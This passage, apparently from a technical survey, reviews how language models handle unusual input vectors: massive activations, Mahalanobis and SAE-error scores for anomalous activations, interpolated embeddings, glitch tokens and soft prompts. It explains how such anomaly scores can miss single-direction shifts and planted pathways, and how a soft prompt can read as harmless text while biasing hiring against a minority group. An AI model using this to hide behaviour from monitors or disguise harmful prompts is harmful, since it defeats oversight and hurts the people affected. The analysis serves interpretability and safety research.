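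Such a position is probably useful to attention heads that have nothing relevant to retrieve, because softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1 and the weight has to go somewhere. Sun and colleagues found that once massive values appear, heads concentrate their attention on the tokens that carry them. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* reports that the heads copy nearly the same thing from those tokens to every token, so what they copy works like a constant added to the stream. The first token suits this role because it is the only one that every token can attend to.

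Researchers disagree about whether models need these values or just end up with them. The values shrink, with little loss in performance, if a developer adds explicit constants to attention or normalises its queries and keys. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) tried to make them unnecessary by splitting the residual stream into a scratchpad and a protected channel from which the model reads its answer. In models with 160 and 290 million weights, a large coordinate reappeared in the protected channel, mostly at the first token. Vemula takes this as a sign that the values have a function. The evidence is thin. In the larger model, the coordinate was only 7 times the median, compared with 28 times in the standard design, and both are well short of the usual factor of 1,000. The standard model's large coordinate was also no larger at the first token than elsewhere,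 so the protected channel did not simply restore the standard model's pattern.

### Checking the contrast between Qwen and Llama

Li and Subramani (2025) report in *Model Internal Sleuthing* that the largest activation value in Qwen2.5-1.5B reaches about 8,000 in the middle layers, while the largest in Llama-3-8B is only 30 to 40. By the usual criterion, the Llama model would have no massive activations.

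That conclusion is probably wrong, because the comparison seems to leave out Llama's first position. Li and Subramani read activations only at the words they were studying. Llama's tokenizer adds a start marker, so none of these words is ever the first token. The Qwen2.5, GPT-2 and Pythia tokenizers add no such marker by default, so the first word of a sentence occupies the first position. Raman and colleagues included the first position and found values there of about 300 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 9,060 in Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen's values are therefore about 30 times Llama's, rather than 200 times or more.

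Massive activations also distort average norms. If 99 activations in a text have length 20 and the first has length 2,970, the average is 49.5. A steering vector scaled to that average would be about two and a half times as long as most of the activations it is meant to change. Excluding the first position from the average fixes this for models like Llama 2 13B, but in Mixtral other tokens also have massive values, so the median norm is a safer reference.

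### Effective dimension

Activations have thousands of coordinates, but they may vary mainly in a few directions. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the most variance, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The number of these directions needed to account for a chosen share of the variance, such as 90%, is a common measure of effective dimension.

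Li and Subramani computed the number of principal components needed to explain a given share of the variance at each layer, for models from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, Gemma and OLMo-2, the number fell gradually with depth and stayed in the hundreds. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, it dropped sharply in the middle layers, where one or two components accounted for 50% to 90% of the variance, and rose again in the last layers. The drop coincided with very large activation coordinates.

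A handful of first tokens could be enough to cause this collapse. Suppose one activation in fifty has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate and the others are near zero there. The variance of that coordinate is then 0.02 × 0.98 × 8,000², or about 1.25 million. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,535 other coordinates, and each would need a standard deviation of about 29 for their total variance to match. At ordinary positions in Llama-3-8B, the largest single value is barely higher than 29. The collapse therefore does not show that the middle layers of Qwen2.5 represent ordinary words in one or two dimensions.

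The effective dimension of activations also depends on the text used to measure it. Guda uses the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is k. After removing the direction of the token each model was about to predict, he got a ratio of about 4 for the prompts that ask for one word and about 22 for the opening sentences of stories, averaged over ten chat models. A figure from narrow prompts will therefore make the typical region seem to have fewer dimensions than it does. Small samples also limit the result, because forty prompts can vary in at most 39 directions however the model works.

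Guda also found that the directions in which activations vary most lie about 84° to 86° from the direction that raises the predicted token's score. A large shift along one of these directions may therefore have little direct effect on the next token.

### Scoring one activation

The simplest way to measure how unusual an activation is is to compare its norm with the norms of ordinary activations at the same layer. This detects a steered activation several times the usual length, but it ignores direction. A random vector of average length would look typical, although Heimersheim and Turner found that random vectors switch on about four times as many feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL as real activations do.

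The cosine between an activation and the layer's average activation depends on direction, and will be low for a random vector if activations share a strong common component. It doesn't depend on length, so scaling an activation up a hundredfold leaves it unchanged. It is also the same for all activations at a given angle from the average, whichever way they deviate.

Mahalanobis distance corrects for the fact that some directions vary more than others:

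D(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which shows how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, computing D means dividing each coordinate's deviation from μ by that coordinate's standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root.

Suppose activations have three coordinates and an average of (0, 0, 1000), with a standard deviation of 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. A shift of 10 from the average along the first coordinate has a Mahalanobis distance of 10/100 = 0.1, well within ordinary variation. The same shift along the second has a distance of 10/1 = 10, which a Gaussian would almost never produce. The other scores are the same for both shifts, since each moves the point by 10 in plain distance, changes the norm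 from 1,000 to 1,000.05 and lowers the cosine to the average from 1 to 0.99995.

In a real model, the second shift would be harder to spot. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 coordinates, D² averages 4,096 and has a standard deviation of about 90. A shift of ten standard deviations along one direction adds about 100 to D², only slightly more than its standard deviation. A single score for the whole vector can miss an extreme value in one direction, so experimenters who steer along a known direction should also check the projection onto that direction.

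The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate. With 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate has no inverse unless there are more samples than coordinates. Common remedies are adding a small constant to every variance or keeping only the main principal components. Both change the score most in the directions with the least variance, where Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive.

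Another score is an SAE's reconstruction error, the length of the part of an activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, usually divided by the length of the activation. A large error suggests that the activation contains something absent from the SAE's training data. But ordinary activations also have some error, so the score should be compared with the error on ordinary text. The SAE may also reconstruct some very strange activations well, such as one with an SAE direction added at twenty times its usual strength, or one that combines two directions that never occur together in text. Recording how strongly each direction is active, and which directions are active together, would catch some of these cases.

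None of these scores measures whether the later layers work properly, as Liu and Chen's planted pathways showed.

### What a Gaussian description gets wrong

Mahalanobis distance uses only the mean and covariance. These completely describe a Gaussian distribution, but ordinary activations can have the same mean and covariance as a Gaussian and still be distributed very differently.

Massive activations are the clearest case. If a coordinate is 1,000 in one activation out of a hundred and close to zero in the rest, its average is about 10 and its standard deviation is about 100, much like the first coordinate in the example above. A value of 100 is then only 0.9 standard deviations from the average, so it looks ordinary, yet no activation has a value near 100. Computing the average and covariance separately for the positions with massive values removes this particular error.

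D is also misleading near the average, where it is lowest, because real activations lie in a shell away from the average. Even for Gaussian data, a D far below √d is as suspicious as one far above it. Methods that pull steered activations towards the average can therefore lower D while producing a vector unlike any natural one.

The linear representation hypothesis implies that activations also differ from a Gaussian in which features are present. If an activation is a sum of a few active features out of many thousands, a sample from a Gaussian with the same covariance would instead contain a little of almost every feature. Guda's test of the distribution's shape does not settle this, because it concerns only the squared norm, and many different arrangements of directions would give the same norms. The squared norm was fairly close to Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis (a measure of heavy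 tails that is 0 for a Gaussian) of about 0.6 in absolute value. More flexible descriptions exist, including a diffusion model trained on activations, which researchers have used to keep steered activations close to natural ones.

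## Input vectors between and away from token embeddings

The simplest input that is not a token is a mixture of two tokens. From the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas", an experimenter can compute

x(t) = (1 − t) · e(apples) + t · e(bananas)

and move t from 0 to 1. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, put such vectors into ordinary sentences and recorded the next-token probabilities in six models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families.

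When Llama 3 8B was asked whether a mixture of "apples" and "bananas" was red, its answer moved smoothly from "yes" near apples to "no" near bananas. When asked whether the mixture was a fruit, it answered "yes" at every point on the line. Asked for the mixture's most common colour, Llama 3, Gemma 1 and Mistral, and to some extent Gemma 2, answered "green" in the middle of the line. A prompt to repeat the word produced only tokens related to apples and bananas, so the vectors in between did not act as a third word. Mixtures of "cats" and "dogs" always counted as animals, but whether they meowed depended on the point on the line.

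Marro and colleagues interpret the green answer as a sign that these models have a concept of a fruit between the two whose colour is neither red nor yellow, but green could also be the top answer simply because both fruits are sometimes green. Suppose the scores before softmax are 3 for red, 2 for green and 0 for yellow after "apples", and 0, 2 and 3 after "bananas". Green then has a probability of 26% in both cases. If the scores at the midpoint are the averages, 1.5, 2 and 1.5, green becomes the most likely answer, at 45%. The network is not linear, so its scores need not average in this way, but a new top answer at the midpoint is still weak evidence of a new concept.

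A larger test used 50 pairs of objects and four yes-or-no properties for each pair, with 40 steps between the two sentences. About 59% of the cases were usable, because the two sentences had to contain the same number of tokens. Marro and colleagues divided the steepest slope of each probability curve by the curve's total range. On a line of length 1, a steady change would score 1 and a jump between neighbouring points about 40. The average was 6.2, so answers change gradually, but much of the change can happen within about a sixth of the line. In 21% of cases (32% for Llama 3 and 10% for Gemma 2), the probability of "yes" or "no" strayed at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two ends, so the output for a mixture is usually, but not always, a blend of the outputs for its ingredients.

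### Tokens that last less than a full step

Marro and colleagues also changed how much a token counts, which they call its duration. In ordinary attention, each token's weight is proportional to the exponential of its score. They multiply this by the duration d:

weight of token k ∝ dₖ · exp(scoreₖ)

If every duration is 1, this is ordinary attention. Positions also scale with duration, so a token of duration one half takes up half a position. The method changes attention, but the input vectors are still real token embeddings.

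In one prompt, a sentence contains the word "apple" four times and the model has to say how many fruits it mentions. As the durations of the four words shrink, Llama 3's most likely answer takes each value from 4 down to 1. The same test was run on 200 counting tasks. If the models treated tokens as indivisible, the top answer would never change as the durations shrank. On average, the models gave 2.9 times as many distinct top answers as that, with a ratio of 3.6 for Llama 2 and 1.85 for Mistral. Excluding numbers larger than the real count lowers the average to 2.7. Shrinking whole sentences in a list of four purchases had a similar effect. Shrinking the "13" in "the sum of 24 and 13" moved the first digit of Llama 2's answer from 3 towards 2, as if 13 had only one digit.

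Marro and colleagues conclude that models have a notion of half a token, which people lack. The counting result also follows fairly directly from the formula. Four identical vectors of duration one half add 4 × ½ = 2 units to the attention sum, the same as two vectors of full duration. Because the positions shrink too, a later token that attends to the list receives nearly what it would from a list of two apples, even though the input is new to the model.

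### How training can empty the space between tokens

Training does not require a language model to respond sensibly to vectors between token embeddings. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, tested such vectors in three very small transformers trained on an artificial language. The language has 250 tokens in five categories of 50. A token from category M is always followed by one from N, and a token from P by one from Q, while the fifth category is filler. At many points in training, they averaged the embeddings of all M tokens and of all P tokens, fed the models 200 points on the line between the two averages, and measured the probability the models gave to N and Q tokens.

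Early in training, all three models developed a smooth gradient, predicting N for points near the M centre and Q for points near the P centre. In the model with 8-dimensional embeddings, the gradient remained stable until training ended at 5,000 steps. The two larger models trained for 500,000 steps, during which the gradient faded in the 32-dimensional model and vanished in the 128-dimensional one. The 128-dimensional model gave N tokens very little probability even at the exact centre of M. It still mostly predicted N for real M tokens, although less reliably than before.

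Wang and colleagues attribute this to memorisation, with early updates shaping the whole space and later ones affecting only the neighbourhood of the tokens. The larger models were trained on 8,000 sequences and saw each about 4,000 times, far more often than a large language model sees most of its text. The smooth behaviour of Llama and Gemma models fits the early phase, but models with 128 dimensions or fewer are a weak basis for predicting how Llama and Gemma behave.

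Another possible cause is that the centre became too short. The average of k perpendicular vectors of length 1 has k components of length 1/k, so its squared length is k × 1/k² = 1/k and its norm is

1 / √k

If every pair of k unit vectors has a cosine of c, their average has a norm of √(c + (1 − c)/k), which stays at or above √c however large k is. For 50 perpendicular vectors, the norm is 0.14. Fifty embeddings can become nearly perpendicular in 128 dimensions. If memorisation pushed them apart, the category centre would be about a seventh as long as a token embedding, and the position vector that these models add would swamp it. Rescaling the centre to a token's length would show how much of the failure comes from the difference in length. The same arithmetic applies to soft tokens, the weighted averages of embeddings that some generation methods feed back as input.

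### What normalisation cancels

In a model like Llama, which adds no position vector, the first block would normalise away the short length of such a centre, but the centre's direction would still be a mixture of 50 tokens. The length matters again when the block adds its output to the residual stream. If the output has length 1 and is perpendicular to the embedding, adding it turns an embedding of length 1 by 45°, one of length 0.14 by 82°, and one of length 100 by 0.6°. The layers therefore quickly overwrite a very short input vector but barely change a very long one. Experiments on one older model show signs of the second failure.

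### Definitions of points that are not words

In the LessWrong post *Mapping the semantic void*, mwatkins (2023) explored the embedding space of GPT-J, a 2021 model with 4,096-dimensional embeddings, by inserting arbitrary vectors into the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is" and reading what the model wrote.

GPT-J's token embeddings have a norm of about 2. Their average, the centroid, is 1.72 from the origin, and most tokens are about 1 from the centroid. Most tokens therefore lie near the intersection of two spherical shells, which *Mapping the semantic void* presents as a special zone. Commenters pointed out that any cloud of points with an off-centre average has this geometry in a high-dimensional space. Because 1.72² + 1² is almost exactly 2², each embedding is roughly the sum of a common part of length 1.72 and a perpendicular part of its own of length 1. Two unrelated tokens then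 have a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and their midpoint is only about 7% shorter than either token.

GPT-J defined the centroid, which keeps only what the token embeddings have in common, as "a person who is not a member of a group". In *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024), mwatkins sampled 1,000 random points about as far from the centroid as real tokens are, and 63% of the definitions concerned group membership. Most of the rest were just as vague, such as "to be able to do something", and a few repeated a phrase, such as "a book of the book of the book". Definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10 from the centroid, where they were often specific but arbitrary, such as "a small room or closet". Beyond about 500, most definitions were about group membership again, and they were still grammatical at 10,000.

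The other experiments started from the embeddings of real words such as "broccoli". *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024) describes moving ten of these embeddings towards the centroid, away from it and towards each other. Halfway between two words, the model's definition usually switched abruptly from one to the other, sometimes with a vague definition at the border. Blends were rare, although a point between "Laos" and "trumpet" was defined as a trumpet-like instrument from Laos and Cambodia. The sequel added random noise of various sizes to ten word embeddings and, in some runs, rescaled the result to the word's original distance from the centroid.

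The results agree better when compared by how much of the vector's total length comes from the word's own part, which normalisation preserves. They look unrelated when each one has its own distance scale. The last column below is calculated from the published distances, assuming that noise and other words are perpendicular to both the word's own part and the common part.

| Change to a word's embedding in GPT-J | Where its definition gave way | Own part as a share of total length |
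|---|---|---|
| None | It did not | 0.50 |
| Moved towards the centroid | Usually 0.5 to 0.6 from the centroid | 0.28 to 0.33 |
| Moved towards another word | About halfway | 0.27 |
| Noise added, then rescaled | About 1 from the original embedding | 0.25 |
| Noise added without rescaling | Traces remained at 4.6, the largest size tried | 0.20 |

Results from ten words in one model suggest that a word keeps its meaning until its own part of the vector falls from a half to between a fifth and a third. If this rough pattern holds, an even mixture of three unrelated words would usually lose all three meanings, because each word's share would be about 0.18.

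Moving outwards instead increases the word's own part of the vector. The definition of "broccoli" was still about a vegetable or plant out to a distance of 145 from the centroid, and the definitions of other words held out to distances between 120 and 230 before the group definitions returned. The vector's direction can't explain this late failure, because at a distance of 20 it is already within 5° of its final direction and the definition is still correct. The remaining candidate is the vector's length. A vector 100 times as long as usual hardly changes as the layers add to it, so the later layers receive almost the raw embedding instead of the usual processed activation.

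Models can write the odd definitions without being given strange vectors. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extends the tests to sixteen base models and asks many of them to define an empty pair of quotation marks, with no altered embedding. GPT-J again wrote about a member of a group, and two Pythia models wrote about a person who is not a member of the Mormon church, a definition that random vectors had also produced. mwatkins concludes that normalisation has no central role. The results support the narrower conclusion that models write these definitions when the prompt contains no usable word. Normalisation may still affect which vectors a model treats as no usable word.

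The output stays fluent in nearly all these cases. It usually also makes sense when the input is a mixture of two related words or has a little noise added. With random vectors or a lot of noise, the model confidently gives a definition that doesn't describe anything in particular.

### Noise during training

Some developers add noise to embeddings deliberately. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, did so while fine-tuning models to follow instructions. For a text of L tokens with d-dimensional embeddings, they drew each of the Ld noise values uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied them by α/√(Ld), where α is a constant such as 5. A uniform value between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so the noise has a total length of about

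√(Ld/3) · α/√(Ld) = α/√3

regardless of the length of the text. Each token's share is about α/√(3L), which for α = 5 and 100 tokens is 0.29.

Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca dataset, won 29.8% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model when GPT-4 was the judge. With noise added to its input embeddings during fine-tuning, it won 64.7%, while its scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed. Jain and colleagues attribute the gain to less overfitting, since the model trained with noise copied the wording of its training answers less closely. Its answers were also longer, which judges tend to prefer, but they argue that length alone does not explain the improvement. The gains were smaller with a fine-tuning method that saves memory by storing the weights at 4 bits.

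The benchmark scores show that a model can learn from slightly displaced embeddings without losing what it had already learned. They do not measure how a model performs on noisy input, because the noise was present only during fine-tuning.

### Glitch tokens

Some real tokens have embeddings as unusual as artificial vectors. A tokenizer's vocabulary usually comes from a separate, smaller collection of text than the model's training data, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) calls these tokens under-trained. They are popularly called "glitch tokens", and the best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", from the GPT-2 vocabulary. Such tokens can cause garbled or invented output, and a model often cannot repeat them on request.

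When a model has separate tables for input embeddings and output scores, as many do, a token that is absent from the input receives no gradient on its input embedding. If training applies weight decay, which shrinks weights a little at every step, the embedding drifts towards zero. Without weight decay, it stays at its initial value, which is usually small. Land and Bartolo therefore treat a low norm as a sign that a token is under-trained. In models that share one table, every training step pushes the scores of absent tokens down, which moves their vectors in a common direction. In that case, the sign is a vector close to the average for tokens known to be unused.

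"Fishing for Magikarp" tested candidate under-trained tokens with repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to repeat an ordinary token, and confirmed a candidate if its probability stayed below 1%. It tested the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious embeddings and typically confirmed 5% to 50% of them, or 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. In OLMo, whose training data is public, the warning signs in the embeddings closely tracked how often each token had occurred in that data. A model may fail to repeat a token either because it cannot process the input or because it has learned never to produce that token, and the test does not distinguish these cases.

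Many of GPT-J's glitch tokens are unusually close to the centroid, and most are not close to zero. The token nearest the centroid is only 0.06 away. The glitch tokens near the centroid have the part common to all embeddings and almost nothing of their own, so by the arithmetic above, GPT-J should treat them as no word at all. GPT-3, whose weights are not public, gave this kind of answer when mwatkins prompted it to define " SolidGoldMagikarp", calling it "a person who is not a member of the dominant culture".

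The number of glitch tokens depends heavily on how well the tokenizer matches the training text. Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 glitch tokens in GPT-NeoX 20B and 14 in Pythia 6.7B, which were both trained on the same collection as their tokenizer. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer with different training text and has 178. They confirmed 2,450 in Qwen1.5 32B, which has a vocabulary of about 152,000.

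## Soft prompts learned by gradient descent

Prompt tuning searches for input vectors that make the model do a chosen task, whereas mixing token embeddings or adding noise to them ignores how the model will respond. A developer freezes the model's weights and trains only a soft prompt, which is a few vectors placed in front of the embedded text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, proposed this as a simpler version of prefix tuning, which trains vectors at every layer.

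Suppose the soft prompt has k vectors of width d, and let P be the k by d table that holds them. For an input text x with correct answer y, the loss is

L(P) = −log p(y | P, x)

where p comes from the frozen model, run on the rows of P followed by the token embeddings of x. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes how the loss changes with each number in a network, works back through all the frozen layers to the input and gives the slope of L for every entry of P. Each training step moves P a little way down that slope:

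P ← P − η · ∂L/∂P

Here η is the step size. This rule does not constrain the rows of P to stay near token embeddings. With 20 rows of width 4,096, P has 81,920 numbers, about 0.001% as many as a model with 7 billion weights.

### Performance and model size

Lester and colleagues tested prompt tuning on Google's T5 models using SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks. In small models, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights. The gap shrank as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single vector gave strong results, and the starting values of the vectors no longer mattered. The survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) likewise reports that prompt tuning catches up at about 10 billion weights.

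T5 learned to fill gaps in text marked with special tokens, so Lester and colleagues first trained it further on ordinary text continuation. Without this step, some mid-sized models never learned to give a valid answer on many tasks and scored 0%. These models mostly copied pieces of the input or wrote nothing. A soft prompt cannot easily override an output format that training has built into the frozen weights.

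More recent work gets good results with smaller models too. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, used public models of 7 to 35 billion weights, each available before and after reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards successful answers. They trained 256 vectors on the earlier version of each model to reproduce the later version's correct answers. In 22 of 23 settings, covering mathematics, programming and multi-step software tasks, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the gain from reinforcement learning. On one benchmark, the original Qwen3-32B fixed 24.9% of the software bugs, compared with 44.1% after reinforcement learning and 45.7% for the original with a soft prompt.

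These percentages are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the best version of each prompt using the same benchmarks they used for evaluation. Some gains were also tiny, and the highest recovery, 200%, comes from a gap of only 2.6 points. In a 20-billion-weight model, recovery rose from 51% with 2 vectors to 90% with 32 and 93% with 256, then fell to 88% with 512. Training a small change to the same model's weights did no better than the soft prompt, even though the change had about 10% more trained numbers than the 256 vectors contain.

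Some tasks probably can't be taught by any prompt. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) treats a prompt as evidence that a model uses to infer which of its training tasks it faces. On this account, a model can learn some target tasks only if the developer also changes its weights.

### Where the trained vectors lie

Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, found that soft prompts occupy regions of embedding space distinct from those that contain natural language. Zhang and colleagues measured how far the vectors move in six models. They started each vector at the embedding of a randomly chosen token and compared its direction before and after training. In five of the models, the median cosine between the two was only 0.25 to 0.34. At a cosine of 0.3, the part of the vector perpendicular to the original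 token is

√(1 − 0.3²) / 0.3 ≈ 3.2

times as long as the part along it, so the trained vector consists mostly of something other than its starting token.

Even so, 84% to 100% of the vectors still had their starting token as the nearest one. One would expect this if training moves a vector roughly perpendicular to every token embedding, which shrinks its cosine with all tokens by the same factor and leaves their ranking unchanged.

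A soft prompt does not have to move this far to work. In the sixth model, based on GPT-OSS 20B, the vectors stayed within 3° of real token embeddings (a cosine of 0.999), yet the prompt still had a large effect on the model's output. Cosine does not measure length, however, so the vectors may have grown or shrunk.

A soft prompt's final position depends heavily on its starting position. In *Exploring Embedding Priors in Prompt-Tuning for Improved Interpretability and Control*, Sedov, Kadamba and Karanam (2024) trained 20 vectors on Llama 3.2 1B from several starting distributions, including one that avoided the region where token embeddings are dense. Many of the vectors stayed far from ordinary embeddings. They reached the same final quality wherever they started, though those that started far away took longer. Vectors inserted before the last three layers also worked without overlapping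 ordinary activations. The evidence for these positions comes from one small model and consists of two-dimensional plots, which can hide both distance and overlap.

Less is known about the length of the vectors. In *Nemesis*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied models that match images to text and found that shrinking the soft-prompt vectors at some positions improves performance. They call this the Low-Norm Effect, and they report that shrinking all the vectors can make performance worse. Gradient descent does not necessarily find the best length, which differs between positions.

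An unusual input vector can also lead to unusual activations in later layers. The project page *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026) describes a soft prompt of four vectors for Gemma 3 4B, trained to have the same effect as the instruction "Be concise". Measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical, the soft prompt closed 97% of the gap between the model without the instruction and the model with it. But at layer 17, an SAE's reconstruction error on the soft prompt was about 50 times its error on random tokens. A soft prompt trained to make the model answer in Spanish produced activations much closer to ordinary ones.

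### Useful output from unfamiliar vectors

Soft prompts are the main example of unfamiliar input vectors that don't make a model's output erratic. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models solved competition mathematics problems and wrote working code when their input included 256 vectors whose directions were mostly far from any token's embedding.

The models also handled combinations of vectors that they had never received in training. Zhang and colleagues trained four soft prompts separately on a 4-billion-weight model, for mathematics, programming, science and instruction following, then placed all 1,024 vectors in front of each question. The average score in the four areas rose from 50.4 to 67.8, slightly above the score of a model with all four skills built into its weights. On six benchmarks outside those areas, the mean rose from 50.3 to 56.6, and only the score on a test of truthfulness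 fell, by 0.4 points. Part of the gain came from putting random text in front of the soft prompt in half the training examples. Without this step, the average in the four areas was about two points lower.

The counterexample is limited because gradient descent selects the vectors. Any vector that makes the model write nonsense raises the loss, so training moves away from it. Soft prompts therefore show that useful vectors exist far from token embeddings, but not that they are common there. Random vectors in GPT-J gave fluent but vague or arbitrary definitions. Distance from token embeddings alone is not enough to distinguish learned soft prompts from these random vectors.

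Even trained vectors may work less well when they are far from those that ordinary text produces. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* also describes a soft prompt trained to imitate a model steered towards a literary persona. With it, the model wrote "a scrim of grey, a scrim of wet, a scrim of bone". A second prompt, whose activations at layer 17 were closer to ordinary ones, did not produce this repetition. The comparison uses only one passage from each prompt, and the style they imitate is itself odd.

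### Nearest tokens and waywardness

Replacing each vector in a soft prompt with its nearest token can hint at what the prompt means. Lester and colleagues found that the five nearest tokens to a trained vector were usually related, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", while those nearest to a random vector were not. Prompts trained on a set of yes-or-no questions, about a fifth of which concerned nature or science, often had neighbours such as "science" and "technology". But the sequences of nearest tokens made little sense as a whole. The "Be concise" prompt for Gemma is even harder to read this way. Its nearest tokens include "London" and a Chinese word for "to intimidate", all with a cosine similarity of only about 0.09.

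Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest tokens can spell out almost any text. They chose 62 target texts that had nothing to do with the task, including instructions for other tasks, ordinary sentences and a line of computer code. They then trained a soft prompt for each one with an extra term in the loss:

L′(P) = L(P) + γ · ‖P − E‖² / k

Here E holds the token embeddings of the target text, k is that text's length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly training pulls the prompt towards the text. With γ = 0.01, the prompts for GPT-2 Large did nearly as well as prompts trained without the extra term. The overlap score in the last column is 100 when the nearest tokens reproduce the target text exactly.

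| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to unrelated text | Overlap with the unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9 |
| Type of question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1 |

In one case, a model sorted news articles with 89.2% accuracy using a soft prompt whose nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Training the prompt to stay close to a correct description of the task lowered accuracy by about 1.5% on average, and so did training it to stay close to an unrelated text.

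Khashabi and colleagues explain this by noting that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and that the prompt enters before the first layer, so every layer can act on small differences between them. Consistent with this, the constraint reduced performance less in larger models, by 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest. With only four vectors, though, training could not meet both objectives, and the overlap fell below 60.

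A model can respond gradually along most lines and still respond strongly to a few carefully chosen small changes. Marro and colleagues got smooth answers between "apples" and "bananas" by moving along a single line, whereas gradient descent can adjust all 17,920 numbers in a 14-vector prompt for GPT-2 Large together.

"Nearest" can also be misleading here. Khashabi and colleagues pick the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with the vector. By this measure, a vector p and 1,000p have the same nearest token, so a vector can be arbitrarily far from its nearest token's embedding. The penalty in the loss keeps these particular prompts near the text, but a matching nearest token alone is not evidence of closeness.

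The experiment by Khashabi and colleagues proves that a nearest-token reading of a soft prompt can be false, so nearest tokens are not a reliable safety check. They describe a supplier whose prompt for ranking job applicants reads as a harmless description while it disadvantages a minority group. The experiment does not establish that such readings are false for typical soft prompts, because they started each search at the unrelated text and penalised moving away from it. For ordinary prompts, the better evidence is Zhang and colleagues' finding that the nearest tokens are mostly the random ones that training started from.

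### Other ways to read a soft prompt

Waywardness concerns one method of reading a soft prompt, and other methods give more information. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-OSS's next-token probabilities with and without the mathematics prompt. The prompt closed 86.8% of the KL gap to the version trained with reinforcement learning. It made "But", "Check" and question marks more likely, and "So" and "Thus" less likely, so the model more often questioned an intermediate result before moving on. A written instruction to question and check each intermediate result describes this effect reasonably well, but it closed only 2.1% of the gap.

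Most of the improvement did not require the soft prompt to change how the model processed the question. When Zhang and colleagues let only the answer tokens attend to the soft prompt, 80% of the improvement remained, compared with 33% when only the tokens before the answer could attend to it. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) concludes that soft prompts work through different internal mechanisms from written instructions and worked examples.

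Part of the difficulty comes from the usual training setup. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes training the vectors inside short sentences such as "Be …" and "You should …", with the soft prompt filling the blank. For "Be concise", a prompt trained this way closed 99% of the gap, and the SAE's error at layer 17 fell back towards its usual level. When asked what the new prompt meant, Gemma answered "Be concise". For the earlier prompt, it had given answers such as "Rewrite". The new prompt still activated only 36 of the 532 SAE directions that the real instruction activated. The result comes from three targets in one model, and two of the targets already had a plain description in words.

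### Rounding and transfer

Rounding a soft prompt to its nearest tokens usually makes it ineffective. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) reports that the rounded version loses all of the performance gain. Zhang and colleagues' measurements suggest that this happens because rounding removes the learned shift away from the token, which is the useful part of the vector. Rounding would turn most of their vectors back into the random tokens they started from, and in the GPT-OSS model those starting vectors closed only 2% of the gap.

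Soft prompts do not generally transfer between models. *Genetic Auto-prompt Learning for Pre-trained Code Intelligence Language Models* (2024) states that two models can share a soft prompt only if they have the same embedding layer, and Zhang and colleagues have to train a new one for each model. Even two models that give the same output for every text can fail to share a soft prompt. For example, reordering a model's 4,096 coordinates in the same way in every weight matrix, including the embedding matrix, does not change its output on text. But a soft prompt trained on the original model is still in the old order, so the reordered model receives a scrambled vector. Text avoids this problem because each model looks up its own embeddings.

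Soft prompts transfer much better to new data within the same model. Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts on questions about Wikipedia articles and tested them on six other question sets. On questions about school textbooks, the prompts scored 66.8, compared with 54.3 for a fully fine-tuned model. On the other five sets, the two methods scored within two points of each other.

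## Feeding continuous vectors back into the model

Soft prompts are learned through training, but a model can also produce its own continuous inputs as it generates text. In ordinary generation, only the sampled token's embedding goes back in as the next input. Researchers have also tried feeding back a blend of the likely tokens' embeddings or the model's final activation. A related technique inserts an activation from one text into a different prompt and asks the model to describe the activation.

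### Soft tokens

A soft token is the average of all the token embeddings, weighted by the next-token probabilities:

ẽ = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pᵥeᵥ

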